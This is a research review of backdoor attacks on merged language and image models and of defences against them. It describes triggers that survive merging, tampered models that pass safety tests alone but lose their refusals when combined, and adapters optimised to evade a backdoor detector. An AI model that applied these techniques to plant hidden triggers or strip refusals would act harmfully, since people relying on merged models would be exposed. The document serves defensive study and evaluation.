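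Prompt injection improved least. Zhang, He and colleagues argue that Llama-3-8B often can't carry out the injected task, and point to higher success on Qwen-2.5-7B, a more capable model. But clean Qwen merges were also easier to attack. With task arithmetic, RogueMerge added 20 points for Llama and 23 for Qwen on familiar prompts, and 13 for both on unfamiliar ones, so Qwen's greater capability made little difference to how much the attack added.

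Ordinary test scores did not reveal the backdoor. Averaged over the merged tasks, clean merges scored 121% to 127% of the base model's performance, and merges containing the malicious model scored 127% to 134%. The attacker had trained the malicious model to keep its ordinary abilities under simulated merging, which seems to have made it improve merges more than a clean model would. Someone who picks merges by benchmark score would therefore tend to choose a compromised one.

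RogueMerge weakened in several conditions, though it rarely failed completely. Across all prompts, jailbreaking success fell from 88% in the smallest merges to 63.8% with five merged tasks. Success also fell with DELLA, a method that tends to drop small weight changes, to 54% on familiar prompts and 61% on unfamiliar ones. When the honest contributors started from a further-trained version of Llama-3-8B instead of the original, the backdoor still worked on 84.3% of inputs.

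Zhang, He and colleagues tested coefficients for the malicious model only between 0.25 and 0.4, and the attack succeeded less often towards the lower end. A plain average of ten models gives each a coefficient of 0.1, though the team dismisses such values as rare.

Norm clipping, which limits the length of each task vector, weakened the attack the most. The strictest limit removed the backdoor but lowered the merged model's average score from 132% to 112% of the base model's. A looser limit cut the backdoor's success rate from 99.3% to 40.5% and lowered the score to 123%. Zhang, He and colleagues call this trade-off prohibitive, but the clean merge also scored 123% without clipping. Fine-tuning the malicious model on clean instructions before merging lowered the jailbreaking success rate from 69.8% to 58.3% and barely affected the backdoor.

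### Conflicting results between attacks

Zhang, He and colleagues also tested Merge Hijacking, and its backdoor had a 0% success rate after merging with every method. Yuan and colleagues had reported success rates of 95% to 100% on Llama-3-8B with two of those methods, task arithmetic and DELLA.

Differences between the tests could have affected the results. Yuan and colleagues merged models for short classification tasks and needed one fixed word, whereas Zhang, He and colleagues merged general-purpose fine-tunes and needed a full web address. Merge Hijacking is also sensitive to how strongly it amplifies the backdoor, so a setting that worked in the original merges may have been too weak in the new ones.

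It is hard to tell which result is more typical, because the researchers testing the older attack in each case were promoting a new one and had little reason to adjust the older attack until it worked. The studies show that a single contributor can plant a lasting backdoor in some merges, but not that any one of these attacks works on every merge.

### Measuring similarity between backdoors

Pawlak and colleagues define a backdoor vector as the difference in weights between a backdoored model and a clean one fine-tuned for the same task. These vectors allow direct comparisons of attacks, for example by the cosine similarity between two vectors. Backdoor vectors had similarities of 0.60 to 0.72 for BadMerging, depending on the dataset, and 0.39 to 0.47 for BadNets, which uses a fixed pattern as its trigger. Ordinary task vectors for the same task fell in between, at 0.54 to 0.56.

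These figures need a baseline other than zero. Suppose two backdoored models and one clean model differ only by random variations r₁, r₂ and r₀, all equally long and at right angles to one another. Subtracting the clean model from each of the others gives

r₁ − r₀ and r₂ − r₀

Both vectors contain r₀, so their cosine similarity is 0.5 even though neither has a backdoor. If the vectors being compared share a clean model in this way, the BadNets figures show no special similarity. The BadMerging figures are higher and are better evidence that its backdoors have something in common.

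The other measure, transfer, is how much adding one backdoor vector to a model strengthens or weakens a different backdoor. With BadMerging, transfer was strong between attacks that differed only in their random seed or the trigger's position in the image. It was weaker between attacks with different target labels or tasks. Transfer can also be mostly one-way. A small amount of a fixed-pattern backdoor strengthened a BadMerging backdoor, but the reverse didn't happen.

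Pawlak and colleagues trace these similarities to the shared base model. Merging requires all contributors to start from the same weights, which are usually public, so an attacker can look for inputs that already mislead the base model. Fine-tuned models inherit much of this weakness, which gives the attacker advance knowledge of the merged model. Attacks that exploit the weakness tend to resemble one another.

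### Weakening a backdoor by subtraction

If different backdoors share a direction in weight space, subtracting a known one should weaken an unknown one. Pawlak and colleagues train a backdoor with a simple trigger, such as a white square, calculate its vector k and subtract some of it from the merged model:

W(defended) = W(merged) − s · k

Here s sets the strength of the subtraction. The defender doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger, target or data.

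Suppose the unknown backdoor vector, as it appears in the merged model, has the same length as k and a cosine similarity of 0.5 with it. Subtracting all of k then removes half of the unknown vector's component along its own direction. Subtracting more would remove more of the backdoor but would also change the model in unrelated ways.

The table gives attack success rates for merges of one backdoored model with nine clean ones. The ranges cover two simple triggers. Pawlak and colleagues made the combined attack, which is stronger, by merging several backdoor vectors into one.

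| Attack and task | No defence | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| BadMerging, CIFAR100 | 27.3% | 16.6–20.7% |
| BadMerging, ImageNet100 | 84.0% | 65.3–66.8% |
| Combined attack, CIFAR100 | 97.2% | 89.2–94.7% |
| Combined attack, ImageNet100 | 99.99% | 99.8–99.9% |

Subtraction lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.4 points in these tests, but it left most of each backdoor's effect in place and barely weakened the stronger attack. For BadMerging on CIFAR100, the reduction in the backdoor's effect was smaller than the standard deviation between runs.

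Subtraction had a limited effect, possibly in part because it acts only on what the malicious contributor added. If the trigger already misleads the base model, that weakness remains. As a control, subtracting the difference between two clean models would show how much of the drop comes from disturbing the weights in any direction. Pawlak and colleagues tested only image models, so it is unknown whether subtraction would help against Merge Hijacking or RogueMerge.

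### Evidence of real incidents

All this evidence comes from laboratories. None of the four papers documents a malicious merge on a public model hub, or a real-world merge that inherited a planted backdoor from one of its ingredients. In the experiment that comes closest, Yuan and colleagues merged their own malicious model with public mathematics models, including one from NVIDIA, and reported that the backdoor still worked.

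The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that none exist. A backdoor has no visible effect until someone uses the trigger, people who merge models mostly test the result's abilities, and model cards often don't record where the component models came from. On the other hand, an attacker could publish a backdoored model for people to use directly, so the backdoor wouldn't need to survive a merge.

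A trigger that survives merging doesn't prove malice. Zhang, Chi et al. and Pawlak et al. both point out that a developer could plant one as a watermark, to show later that somebody had used the model in a merge.

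## Models that are safe apart and unsafe when merged

A backdoor built to survive merging is already active in the malicious model, so a good enough test of that model could in principle find it. Researchers have also built models that mostly pass safety tests on their own and become harmful only when merged.

### Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request when its internal refusal score is above 1. The base model scores 1.6, and two fine-tunes each lower the score by 0.4.

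- Each fine-tune alone scores 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2, so it refuses.
- Adding both task vectors to the base gives 1.6 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.8, so the merged model answers.

A safety test records only whether a model refused, so both fine-tunes get the same result as the base model does, although each has only a third of the base model's margin left.

Averaging the two fine-tunes would be safe here, because it halves both changes and gives a score of 1.2. If the score depends linearly on the weights, the average of two models that score above 1 also scores above 1. But real networks aren't linear. Suppose the score is instead the product of two weights in successive layers, both 1.2 in one model and both −1.2 in the other. Each model scores 1.44 and refuses. Their average has 0 for both weights, so it scores 0 and answers. Fine-tunes of one base rarely differ this much, but some of Hammoud and colleagues'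 merges were less safe than any of their parents, with no attacker involved.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Un-Alignment Against Large Language Models*, saw refusals collapse much as they did in the first example. They merged up to seven fine-tunes of Qwen-3.5-9B, adding each task vector at full strength. None of the seven answered more than 4.2% of harmful requests on its own. Merges of two to five models answered none, the merge of six answered 24.2%, and the merge of seven answered 92.5%. When they averaged up to seven models instead, the merges answered none. The researchers suspect that the task vectors interfered with one another and that adding them at full strength made this worse. However, they had tampered with one of the seven models and didn't merge the other six without it, so the collapse may not have been entirely accidental.

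### Four demonstrations

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the earliest of the four studies, *From Purity to Peril*, on image classifiers, text classifiers and two language models, Llama 2 and Mistral, using 12 datasets. The trigger worked no more often than random guessing before the models were merged, and almost every time afterwards. According to Chen and colleagues, the attacker has to control every model in the merge, and such attacks mostly aim to produce a wrong label or a fixed output.

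The other three studies are about refusals. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tampered with pairs of language models in an attack they call TrojanMerge. Ding (2026), in *Colluding LoRA*, did the same with pairs of adapters. Neither attack needs a trigger, so the merged model answers plainly worded harmful requests from anyone. Chen and colleagues tampered with only one model and merged it with untampered ones. Their merged model still refuses most harmful requests unless the trigger is present.

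The table gives attack success rates where there is a trigger and harmful response rates where there isn't. The last three rows use requests from AdvBench.

| Study | What the attacker supplies | Trigger | Before merging | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Every model | Yes | About chance | Nearly 100% |
| Li and colleagues | Both models | No | 3.1–29.0% | 71.9–85.4% |
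| Ding | Both adapters | No | 0% | 98.2–100% |
| Chen and colleagues | One model | Yes | 0% | 85.8–95.8% |

### How safe the parts looked

TrojanMerge is the least convincing case of models that look safe before merging. Li and colleagues used a base model and two fine-tunes from each of three families, so their nine language models form only three merged pairs. The next table gives harmful response rates.

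| Models | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two originals, tested separately | 3.1%, 8.1% | 1.0%, 1.9% | 25.0%, 21.9% |
| Merge of the originals | 1.9% | 3.1% | 24.0% |
| Two tampered models, tested separately | 26.3%, 29.0% | 23.3%, 3.1% | 23.1%, 26.2% |
| Merge of the tampered models | 71.9% | 81.0% | 85.4% |

Li and colleagues describe the tampered models as about as safe as the originals. That is true for Mistral, whose originals already answered about a quarter of the requests, and for one of the Llama 3 models. The other three became much less safe, and anyone who compared them with the originals would have noticed. The tampered models also lost 5 to 16 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Even so, anyone who tested only the parents would have badly underestimated the danger, because every merged model was far more harmful than either parent.

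Ding's adapters were harder to fault. One rewrites text in the style of Shakespeare and the other does mathematics, and each improved Llama 3's predictions on the adapter's own subject. The adapted models scored within about 1.3 points of the original on MMLU and refused fewer than 4% of harmless requests.

On HarmBench, whose requests differ from those used in training, a strict classifier found that the original Llama 3 model gave harmful answers to 5.6% of requests. The rate was 0.9% with the first malicious adapter, 1.6% with the second and 60.5% with both. An ordinary coding adapter that Ding trained for comparison raised the rate to 16.0%, so a hub that screened adapters by harmful response rate would have rejected it before either malicious one. Two checks of the adapters' weights didn't reliably identify the malicious ones either.

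Before merging, Chen and colleagues' tampered model refused all 120 test requests, with or without the trigger, in each of three model families. They detected refusals by searching for refusal phrases. When GPT-5.4 judged whether the answers were harmful, the attack success rate was still zero before merging. After merging it was 71.7% to 85.8%, lower than the rate measured by phrase search.

The attacker in this scenario advertises the tampered model as a safety specialist. Adding it to a merge of Llama models for coding and multilingual questions did raise the share of safe answers on HarmBench from 73.8% to 83.3%, but the merge's coding score fell from 78.3% to 71.6%. A developer who added the model to improve refusals would see the expected improvement, along with a loss of coding ability that is common in merges.

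### Dependence on the combination and the coefficients

Ding's adapters seem to raise the harmful response rate only when combined with each other. When Ding combined each with the ordinary coding adapter, the rates were 16.4% and 4.3%, not meaningfully higher than the coding adapter's own 16.0%. This test covered only one unrelated adapter, so others might still trigger the behaviour. Ding measured harmful responses only for adapters added together at full strength, and infers from maps of the loss that small changes to the coefficients wouldn't prevent the harm. Sets of three and four colluding adapters also produced harmful responses, at rates of about 65%.

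TrojanMerge depends more visibly on the settings. It worked with all four merging algorithms that Li and colleagues tried, giving harmful response rates between 60.6% and 88.1%. But wherever a test didn't fix the merge settings, they searched for the ones that produced the most harm, so an ordinary user might see lower rates. The attack weakened in several conditions:

- **Smaller updates.** Scaling the combined task vector to 0.4 of its size cut the rate for Llama 3 to 20.0%, compared with about 81% at full size.
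- **Unequal shares.** With Mistral, the rate was 84.8% when one model made up 60% of the merge and 46.9% when it made up 90%.
- **Heavy dropping.** Using DARE to drop 80% of the weight changes cut the rate for Llama 3 to 14.2%. For Mistral, the rate stayed above 63% however much DARE dropped.

Li and colleagues also tried Hammoud and colleagues' search, which takes refusals into account when choosing the coefficients. It gave one tampered model nearly all the weight and the other almost none. Li and colleagues count this as a failure of the defence, since the result is hardly a merge. But the result should behave much like a single tampered model, which is far safer than the merge. So the search probably detected the danger and avoided it in the only way it could, by not combining the two models. Its users would lose the second model's skills, but they would have a clear warning that something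 was wrong.

The attack by Chen and colleagues works with a wider choice of partners, because the attacker doesn't know which honest models will go into the merge. It succeeded with task arithmetic, TIES and DARE, and with coefficients from 0.4 to 1.4. Plain averaging did dilute it:

| Models averaged | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 91.7% | 87.5% | 16.7% | 4.2% | 0% | 0% |

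As with the ordinary backdoors that Arora and colleagues diluted, averaging just two or three models offers little protection. The researchers also think an attacker could strengthen the backdoor to withstand smaller coefficients.

Wang and colleagues report that their backdoor persisted across different weightings, scalings and amounts of dropping, as long as the merged model still performed normally. All four attacks assume that the models share a base model, which merging generally requires anyway.

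### Pruning and fine-tuning before and after the merge

Chen and colleagues tested three repairs on their tampered Qwen model, merged with an untampered coding model. Pruning set the smallest 10% of the weights in each layer to zero. Fine-tuning trained the model for a single pass over 200 examples of safe answers. CROW, a more recent method, trains the model to keep its internal activations consistent from one layer to the next. This is meant to break the link between a trigger and its effect. The table shows how often the trigger worked in the merged model.

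| Repair | When applied | Task arithmetic | TIES | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Pruning | Before merging | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning | Before merging | 94.2% | 94.2% | 95.0% |
| CROW | Before merging | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pruning | After merging | 25.0% | 81.7% | 2.5% |
| Fine-tuning | After merging | 25.0% | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| CROW | After merging | 0% | 89.2% | 0% |

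Pruning and CROW removed the backdoor when applied to the tampered model before merging, but left it almost intact when applied to the TIES merge. Fine-tuning helped only after the merge. These results come from one tampered model and one partner, and the tests didn't measure whether the repairs made the model lose any skills. Neither Li and colleagues nor Ding ran comparable tests, so it is unknown whether pruning would also disable their attacks.

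The trigger had never worked on the tampered model alone, but after that model was fine-tuned before merging, it worked on 95.8% of requests, even though the training consisted of safe answers. Chen and colleagues' theory offers a possible explanation. They prove that if merging moves a model's weights by at most a distance ρ and makes it unsafe, the model must have started within ρ of the boundary between safe and unsafe weights. In the first example, such a model would score 1.2 when the threshold is 1. Any change to the weights, including fine-tuning, could take such a model across the boundary if it moved them far enough in the wrong direction.

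Two more tests on a tampered Llama model fit this account. Storing its weights at lower precision, which rounds every weight slightly, raised its harmful response rate from 0% to 72.5% without the trigger and 91.7% with it. Fine-tuning the model gently on 1,000 ordinary instructions, at a tenth of the learning rate used on the Qwen model, left both rates at 0.8%.

This suggests a simple extra check for someone who has only the separate models, which is to change a model's weights slightly and test its refusals again. A sudden loss of refusals would be a reason not to merge the model, though it wouldn't prove tampering, because ordinary models can also lose refusals when their weights change. A model that passes could still be unsafe to merge, since the gentle fine-tuning exposed nothing.

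### What to test

Whoever merges the models needs to test the result, however thoroughly others have tested the parts. A hub can't do this for them in advance. Among n adapters there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so for 1,000 adapters the number is

1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500

A collection of 1,000 models contains 499,500 pairs, and testing one merge of each pair would take about 347 days at one minute per test. Testing the 166,167,000 sets of three would take about 316 years. Each pair can also be merged with many methods and coefficients, and each new upload would add about 1,000 pairs.

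Only adapters for the same base model need checking together, which reduces the number of pairs. If the 1,000 adapters were divided equally among ten base models, there would be 49,500 pairs to check. But public hubs hold far more than 1,000 adapters. Ding's example is a repository of 10,000, which has almost 50 million pairs.

The person merging has a much smaller task, because they need to test only one combination. Sending ordinary harmful requests to the merged model would have exposed both TrojanMerge and the colluding adapters, since neither needs a trigger. The person merging has to repeat the test after any change to the models or coefficients, because a small change in settings can sharply increase the harm.

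The same test could easily miss a merging-conditional backdoor. In the main tests by Chen and colleagues, merges of two or three models still refused most AdvBench requests that came without the trigger. The highest harmful response rate was 17.5% according to the search for refusal phrases and 33.3% according to GPT-5.4. The Qwen merges answered none of these requests by either measure, so they would have passed. BEAT, which looks for signs of a trigger in incoming requests, was no better than guessing on two of the tampered models and only slightly better on the third. On the merged models, it ranked a request with the trigger as more suspicious than one without it 94% to 100% of the time. But BEAT can detect the trigger only when someone sends it, so it is more useful for monitoring a merged model in use than for approving one before release.

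## Screening, cleaning and blocking merges

Other defences work before anyone uses the merged model. A hub, or anyone else with the files, can inspect models before a merge. The person merging can clean the result afterwards. A publisher can try to stop others from merging its model.

### Inspecting adapters before a merge

The simplest inspection is to check for unusual weights, such as a task vector much longer than the others. Length is a crude sign, and limiting it strictly enough to remove RogueMerge's backdoor also made the merged model somewhat less capable.

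A trained detector instead learns from examples what backdoors do to weights. For *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) made 13,300 adapters, some clean and some backdoored, and trained classifiers to tell them apart. An adapter stores each weight change as two thin matrices, B and A. PEFTGuard multiplies them to get the full change, Δ = BA, which has the same shape whatever the adapter's rank. It then stacks the changes from every layer, which for Llama-2-7B gives 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers. A small neural network compresses the stack and labels the adapter as clean or backdoored. The method doesn't require running the language model or knowing the trigger.

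PEFTGuard needs labelled examples of clean and backdoored adapters made for the same base model. In one test, training on 100 adapters gave 97% accuracy, and training on 200 gave 100%. On Llama-2-7B, it correctly classified 98.3% to 100% of adapters when its training data included the same attack.

Unfamiliar attacks are harder. The next table shows accuracy on four attacks when the detector's training left that attack out. Guessing would score 50%.

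| Attack left out of training | Trained on one other attack | Trained on the three others |
|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 50.0–56.7% | 90% |
| Fixed sentence | 50.0–61.3% | 93% |
| Sentence structure | 50.0–54.3% | 91% |
| Biblical style | 50.0–95.3% | 95% |

Training on three attacks seems to help a great deal, but Sun and colleagues also changed the training method for those detectors and averaged the weights of three classifiers, so the variety of attacks may not explain all of the improvement. Some of the failures look fixable. The detector trained only on fixed sentences classified 64.3% of the biblical-style adapters correctly, but it nearly always ranked a backdoored adapter as more suspicious than a clean one. Its cut-off was in the wrong place, and a few adapters known to be clean might be enough to correct it.

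The detector's accuracy also depends on the adapters' training method. After training on ordinary LoRA adapters, the detector worked on three LoRA variants but failed on a fourth, AdaLoRA, ranking every clean adapter as more suspicious than every backdoored one. A base model with weight matrices of a different size needs a new classifier. Since the researchers made all the adapters themselves, the tests don't show how often the detector would wrongly flag adapters that other people trained with varied data and settings.

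False alarms matter on a hub because most uploads are presumably clean. If 10 of 10,000 adapters have backdoors and a detector classifies 95% of both backdoored and clean adapters correctly, it will catch nine or ten of the backdoored ones but also flag about 500 clean ones. A flag is therefore a reason to test an adapter further rather than delete it.

An attacker may also try to evade the detector. Adding random noise to the weights never worked, but small changes optimised against a copy of the detector did. In one setting, 65% of the altered adapters passed as clean, and the backdoor still worked on 79% of triggered inputs on average, with no loss of clean accuracy. Sun and colleagues' conclusion that attackers must give up a lot to evade detection holds for their cruder attacks but not for this one.

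PEFTGuard's examples are ordinary backdoors that work before merging. The detector might not recognise colluding adapters, which cause harm only in combination.

Someone with clean data can try to clean a suspicious adapter before merging it. Of the three methods Sun and colleagues tested, fine-mixing worked best. It mixes the backdoored weights with those of the base model and then fine-tunes the result. On a film-review classifier, it cut the attack success rate from 100% to 7.2%, compared with 4.6% for a model with no backdoor, and accuracy fell only from 96.9% to 96.1%. Fine-tuning alone reduced the attack success rate to 9.8% and accuracy to 93.9%. These results cover one attack on one task, and fine-tuning before merging had no effect on the merging-conditional backdoor of Chen and colleagues.

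### Cleaning a merged model with an anti-backdoor task vector

People merging models often can't tell which one is malicious. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (June 2026) introduced Linear Feature Path Minimization (LFPM), which works without that knowledge by training an extra task vector meant to counteract backdoors and merging it with the others.

The method relies on the near-linear behaviour of features, the numbers that a network computes from an input. If a feature is 2 in one model and 6 in another, an equal mixture of their weights should give a feature of about 4. In general, for models A and B fine-tuned from the same base,

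f((1 − α) · W_A + α · W_B) ≈ (1 − α) · f(W_A) + α · f(W_B)

The error in this approximation is at most

½ · α(1 − α) · β · ‖W_A − W_B‖²

where β measures how sharply the features can curve as the weights change. At α = ½ the bound is (β/8) · ‖W_A − W_B‖², which has the same form as Song and Zheng's bound on the loss. At α = 0.9 it is only about a third as large, so the approximation is safer near either end of the line.

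LFPM uses this to train a good mixture without repeatedly mixing the weights:

1. Collect clean, labelled images. The experiments used 10,000 from ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, and none from the tasks in the merge.
2. Split the merged model's 512 features into two sets of directions. One set, with 16 directions, should say little about what is in the picture, and the other should be enough to classify it.
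3. Learn a stand-in for the unknown trigger. This is an addition to the input that moves the merged model's features a long way along the 16 directions, in much the same way for every image, but hardly changes how the base model represents the picture's content.
4. Fine-tune a copy of the base model to give the correct labels with and without the stand-in, then merge it with the suspect model to get a starting point for the anti-backdoor model.
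5. Train the anti-backdoor model further, so that a mixture of its features and the suspect model's features also gives the correct labels. At each step, vary the stand-in slightly to make this as hard as possible.
6. Subtract the base to get the anti-backdoor task vector, τ(anti), and merge:

W(cleaned) = W₀ + (1 − α) · τ(merged) + α · τ(anti)

The experiments used α = 0.5 against BadMerging and 0.8 against LoBAM, an attack that amplifies the backdoor's weight changes. At 0.8, the cleaned model keeps only a fifth of the original merged task vector directly, although the anti-backdoor model also contains some of it from step 4.

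The researchers tested LFPM on merges of six CLIP image classifiers. The table gives average accuracy over the six tasks and the attack success rate on the targeted task, which is recognising car models. Subtraction is Pawlak and colleagues' defence. Path-aware minimisation is Min and colleagues' method, used here with LFPM's stand-in trigger. The last two columns give results for BadMerging on a larger version of CLIP.

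| Defence | Accuracy, BadMerging | Attack success, BadMerging | Accuracy, LoBAM | Attack success, LoBAM | Accuracy, larger CLIP | Attack success, larger CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 98.4% | 58.4% | 86.1% | 65.0% | 85.0% |
| Subtraction | 42.9% | 64.2% | 38.8% | 8.6% | 58.7% | 90.3% |
| Path-aware minimisation | 46.7% | 4.4% | 52.2% | 3.1% | 56.6% | 23.6% |
| LFPM | 58.7% | 0.5% | 54.5% | 3.8% | 61.9% | 0.9% |

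LFPM nearly removed the backdoor in all three settings and kept more accuracy than the other defences, though path-aware minimisation was slightly better at stopping LoBAM. A version of BadMerging redesigned to get around LFPM worked on 2.4% of images, compared with almost 100% without a defence. With two malicious contributors, LFPM cut the average success rate of their attacks from 91.9% to 5.3%.

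The BadMerging trigger also worked on 79.3% of images in the separate car classifier, which had no backdoor. Unlike subtraction, LFPM trains the model to resist the trigger's effect, whatever its source. This may be why the trigger's success rate after LFPM was so far below the clean classifier's rate.

Accuracy fell unevenly across tasks, which the average does not show. In the first BadMerging test, accuracy on satellite images fell from 62.2% to 45.7% and on traffic signs from 43.1% to 33.3%, while the other four tasks lost at most 3 points. ImageNet consists mostly of ordinary photographs, so the extra training probably did least to preserve these two skills. A defender could try adding a few images from each task to that training.

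The theory also doesn't fully cover the main result. After training, the features stayed nearly linear only for α between about 0.6 and 1, but the researchers merged at 0.5 to remove BadMerging, so the linear approximation doesn't guarantee the low attack success rate they measured. They also didn't report whether a cleaned model relearns its backdoor from a few poisoned images, as many purified models did in tests by Min and colleagues.

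All these experiments used image classifiers. Adapting the work to language models would require replacing the correct label with a correct reply, including a refusal when the request is harmful, and finding a stand-in for triggers made of words. The safety-aware masks of Yang and colleagues have the same limitation.

### Making a model fail when merged

A publisher may want people to use a model but not merge it. Older protections change the finished weights so that the model gives the same outputs but its weights no longer match those of other models fine-tuned from the same base. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, both equal to 1. Changing them to a = 4 and b = 0.25 leaves the product at 1. If someone averages this network with an unprotected copy, a becomes 2.5 and b becomes 0.625, so the product is about 1.56 instead of 1. In a large network,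 thousands of such mismatches can ruin the merge.

These protections need the full set of weights, so they don't suit adapters. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied two of them to adapters. One reduced the adapters to about chance accuracy even before merging, and the other barely affected merging.

Their own method, TRAP², builds the protection in during fine-tuning. It trains an update Δ that works only at full strength, with a merging coefficient of 1, by minimising

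L(W₀ + Δ) − λ · average of L(W₀ + s · Δ)

where L is the loss on the task and s, the merging coefficient, varies at random over a range that leaves out values near 1. The minus sign rewards the update for failing at those other strengths, and λ sets how much this counts. (The full version also gives small values of s more weight.)

For example, take two updates that both have a loss of 0.1 at full strength. At other strengths, the first has an average loss of 0.3 and the second has an average loss of 5. Subtracting λ = 0.05 times the average loss gives totals of 0.1 − 0.015 = 0.085 and 0.1 − 0.25 = −0.15, so minimizing the total favors the second, more fragile update.

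On eight image tasks, protected adapters were as accurate on their own as ordinary ones, averaging 88.1%. Jang and colleagues then merged one protected adapter with seven unprotected ones and searched for the best coefficient, with 1 among the values tried. Task arithmetic gave an average accuracy of 23.1%, compared with 48.3% when no adapter was protected and 42.5% for the base model alone. Accuracy fell less with some other methods, such as CART, a refinement of weight averaging, where it dropped from 49.6% to 41.3%.

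The method also worked with full fine-tuning and on two sets of mathematics problems with Llama-3.1-8B. Fine-tuning a protected merge on task data raised its accuracy to only 45.5%, whereas an unprotected merge reached 56.9%. The extra computation for the publisher is modest, with each training step taking 1.72 times as long, but λ needs tuning for each dataset.

### How well the protection holds

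In *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues showed in June 2026 that someone with the public base model can largely undo the older protections without knowing which one the publisher used. They report recovering up to 97% of an unprotected merge's performance. In one set of image merges, a protection called PaRaMS cut accuracy on the protected tasks from 67.2% to 5.5%, and undoing it brought accuracy back to 66.4%.

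Guo and colleagues studied protections that transform weights after training. TRAP² has no such transformation to reverse, so their result doesn't show that it would fail in the same way. Guo and colleagues also propose a stronger protection that begins during fine-tuning and withstood their attack. Neither result shows how these newer methods would fare against an attack designed specifically for them.

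### Whether blocking merges makes models safer

Jang and colleagues give safety and licensing as reasons to block merges, but their main experiments measure only task accuracy, not refusals. Guo and colleagues treat the problem as one of intellectual property.

Protecting a chat model against merging could have a safety benefit. If the model breaks whenever someone mixes it with its base, people can't strip its refusals that way. But they could still remove the refusals by fine-tuning it on harmful examples. Protection also doesn't stop malicious contributors from publishing models that merge well.

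Blocking merges could even make safety worse. Farn and colleagues repair a model by scaling down its fine-tuning update, but TRAP² trains the update to fail when scaled down, so a well-meaning user who tried this repair on a protected model would probably break it. A protected adapter can also damage the skills of the unprotected adapters merged with it, and nobody has checked whether it damages their refusals.

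The protection therefore mainly serves ownership. Jang and colleagues suggest that publishers who use it include a short note saying that the model is meant to work alone and may not merge reliably. The note would at least keep other people from discovering this by accident.

### Checks that hubs and users can make now

**Testing the merged model on harmful requests** has the best evidence behind it, because a simple test would have exposed both the unsafe merges that Hammoud and colleagues made and Ding's colluding adapters.

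If a model answers none of n harmful requests in a test, its true rate of harmful responses to requests of that kind could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence, or 1.5% for 200 requests. This bound applies only to requests like those tested, so even a large test can miss a backdoor.

Screening should also include harmless requests, because a merged model that refuses too much can still pass a test on harmful ones. There is less evidence about over-refusal in merged models, mainly because few studies measure it. A few hundred harmless requests that sound dangerous would be enough to reveal a serious problem.

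**Both tests need repeating when the coefficients change.** Chen and colleagues' merge of seven Qwen fine-tunes was safe as an average but not at full strength. *From Parameters to Feature Space* measures backdoor attack success at every value of the coefficient α, since the best value may vary from one use to another. A new ingredient, a new merging method or a switch to lower precision also calls for retesting.

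A useful record of where a merged model came from names the exact version of every ingredient model, its base model and training data, and the merging method and coefficients. A mergekit recipe already contains much of this, so publishing it with the model takes almost no work. A hub could also check a claimed base model automatically. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only a little, so a large difference from the claimed base would often reveal a false claim.

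Nobody seems to have tested whether such records lead to safer merges, so the case for them is indirect. A record could reveal that two models share a poisoned dataset, and it would identify the right aligned model for a repair and the right classifier for PEFTGuard. When someone finds a backdoor in a model, the hub could also use a record of the model's descendants to decide which merges to test first.
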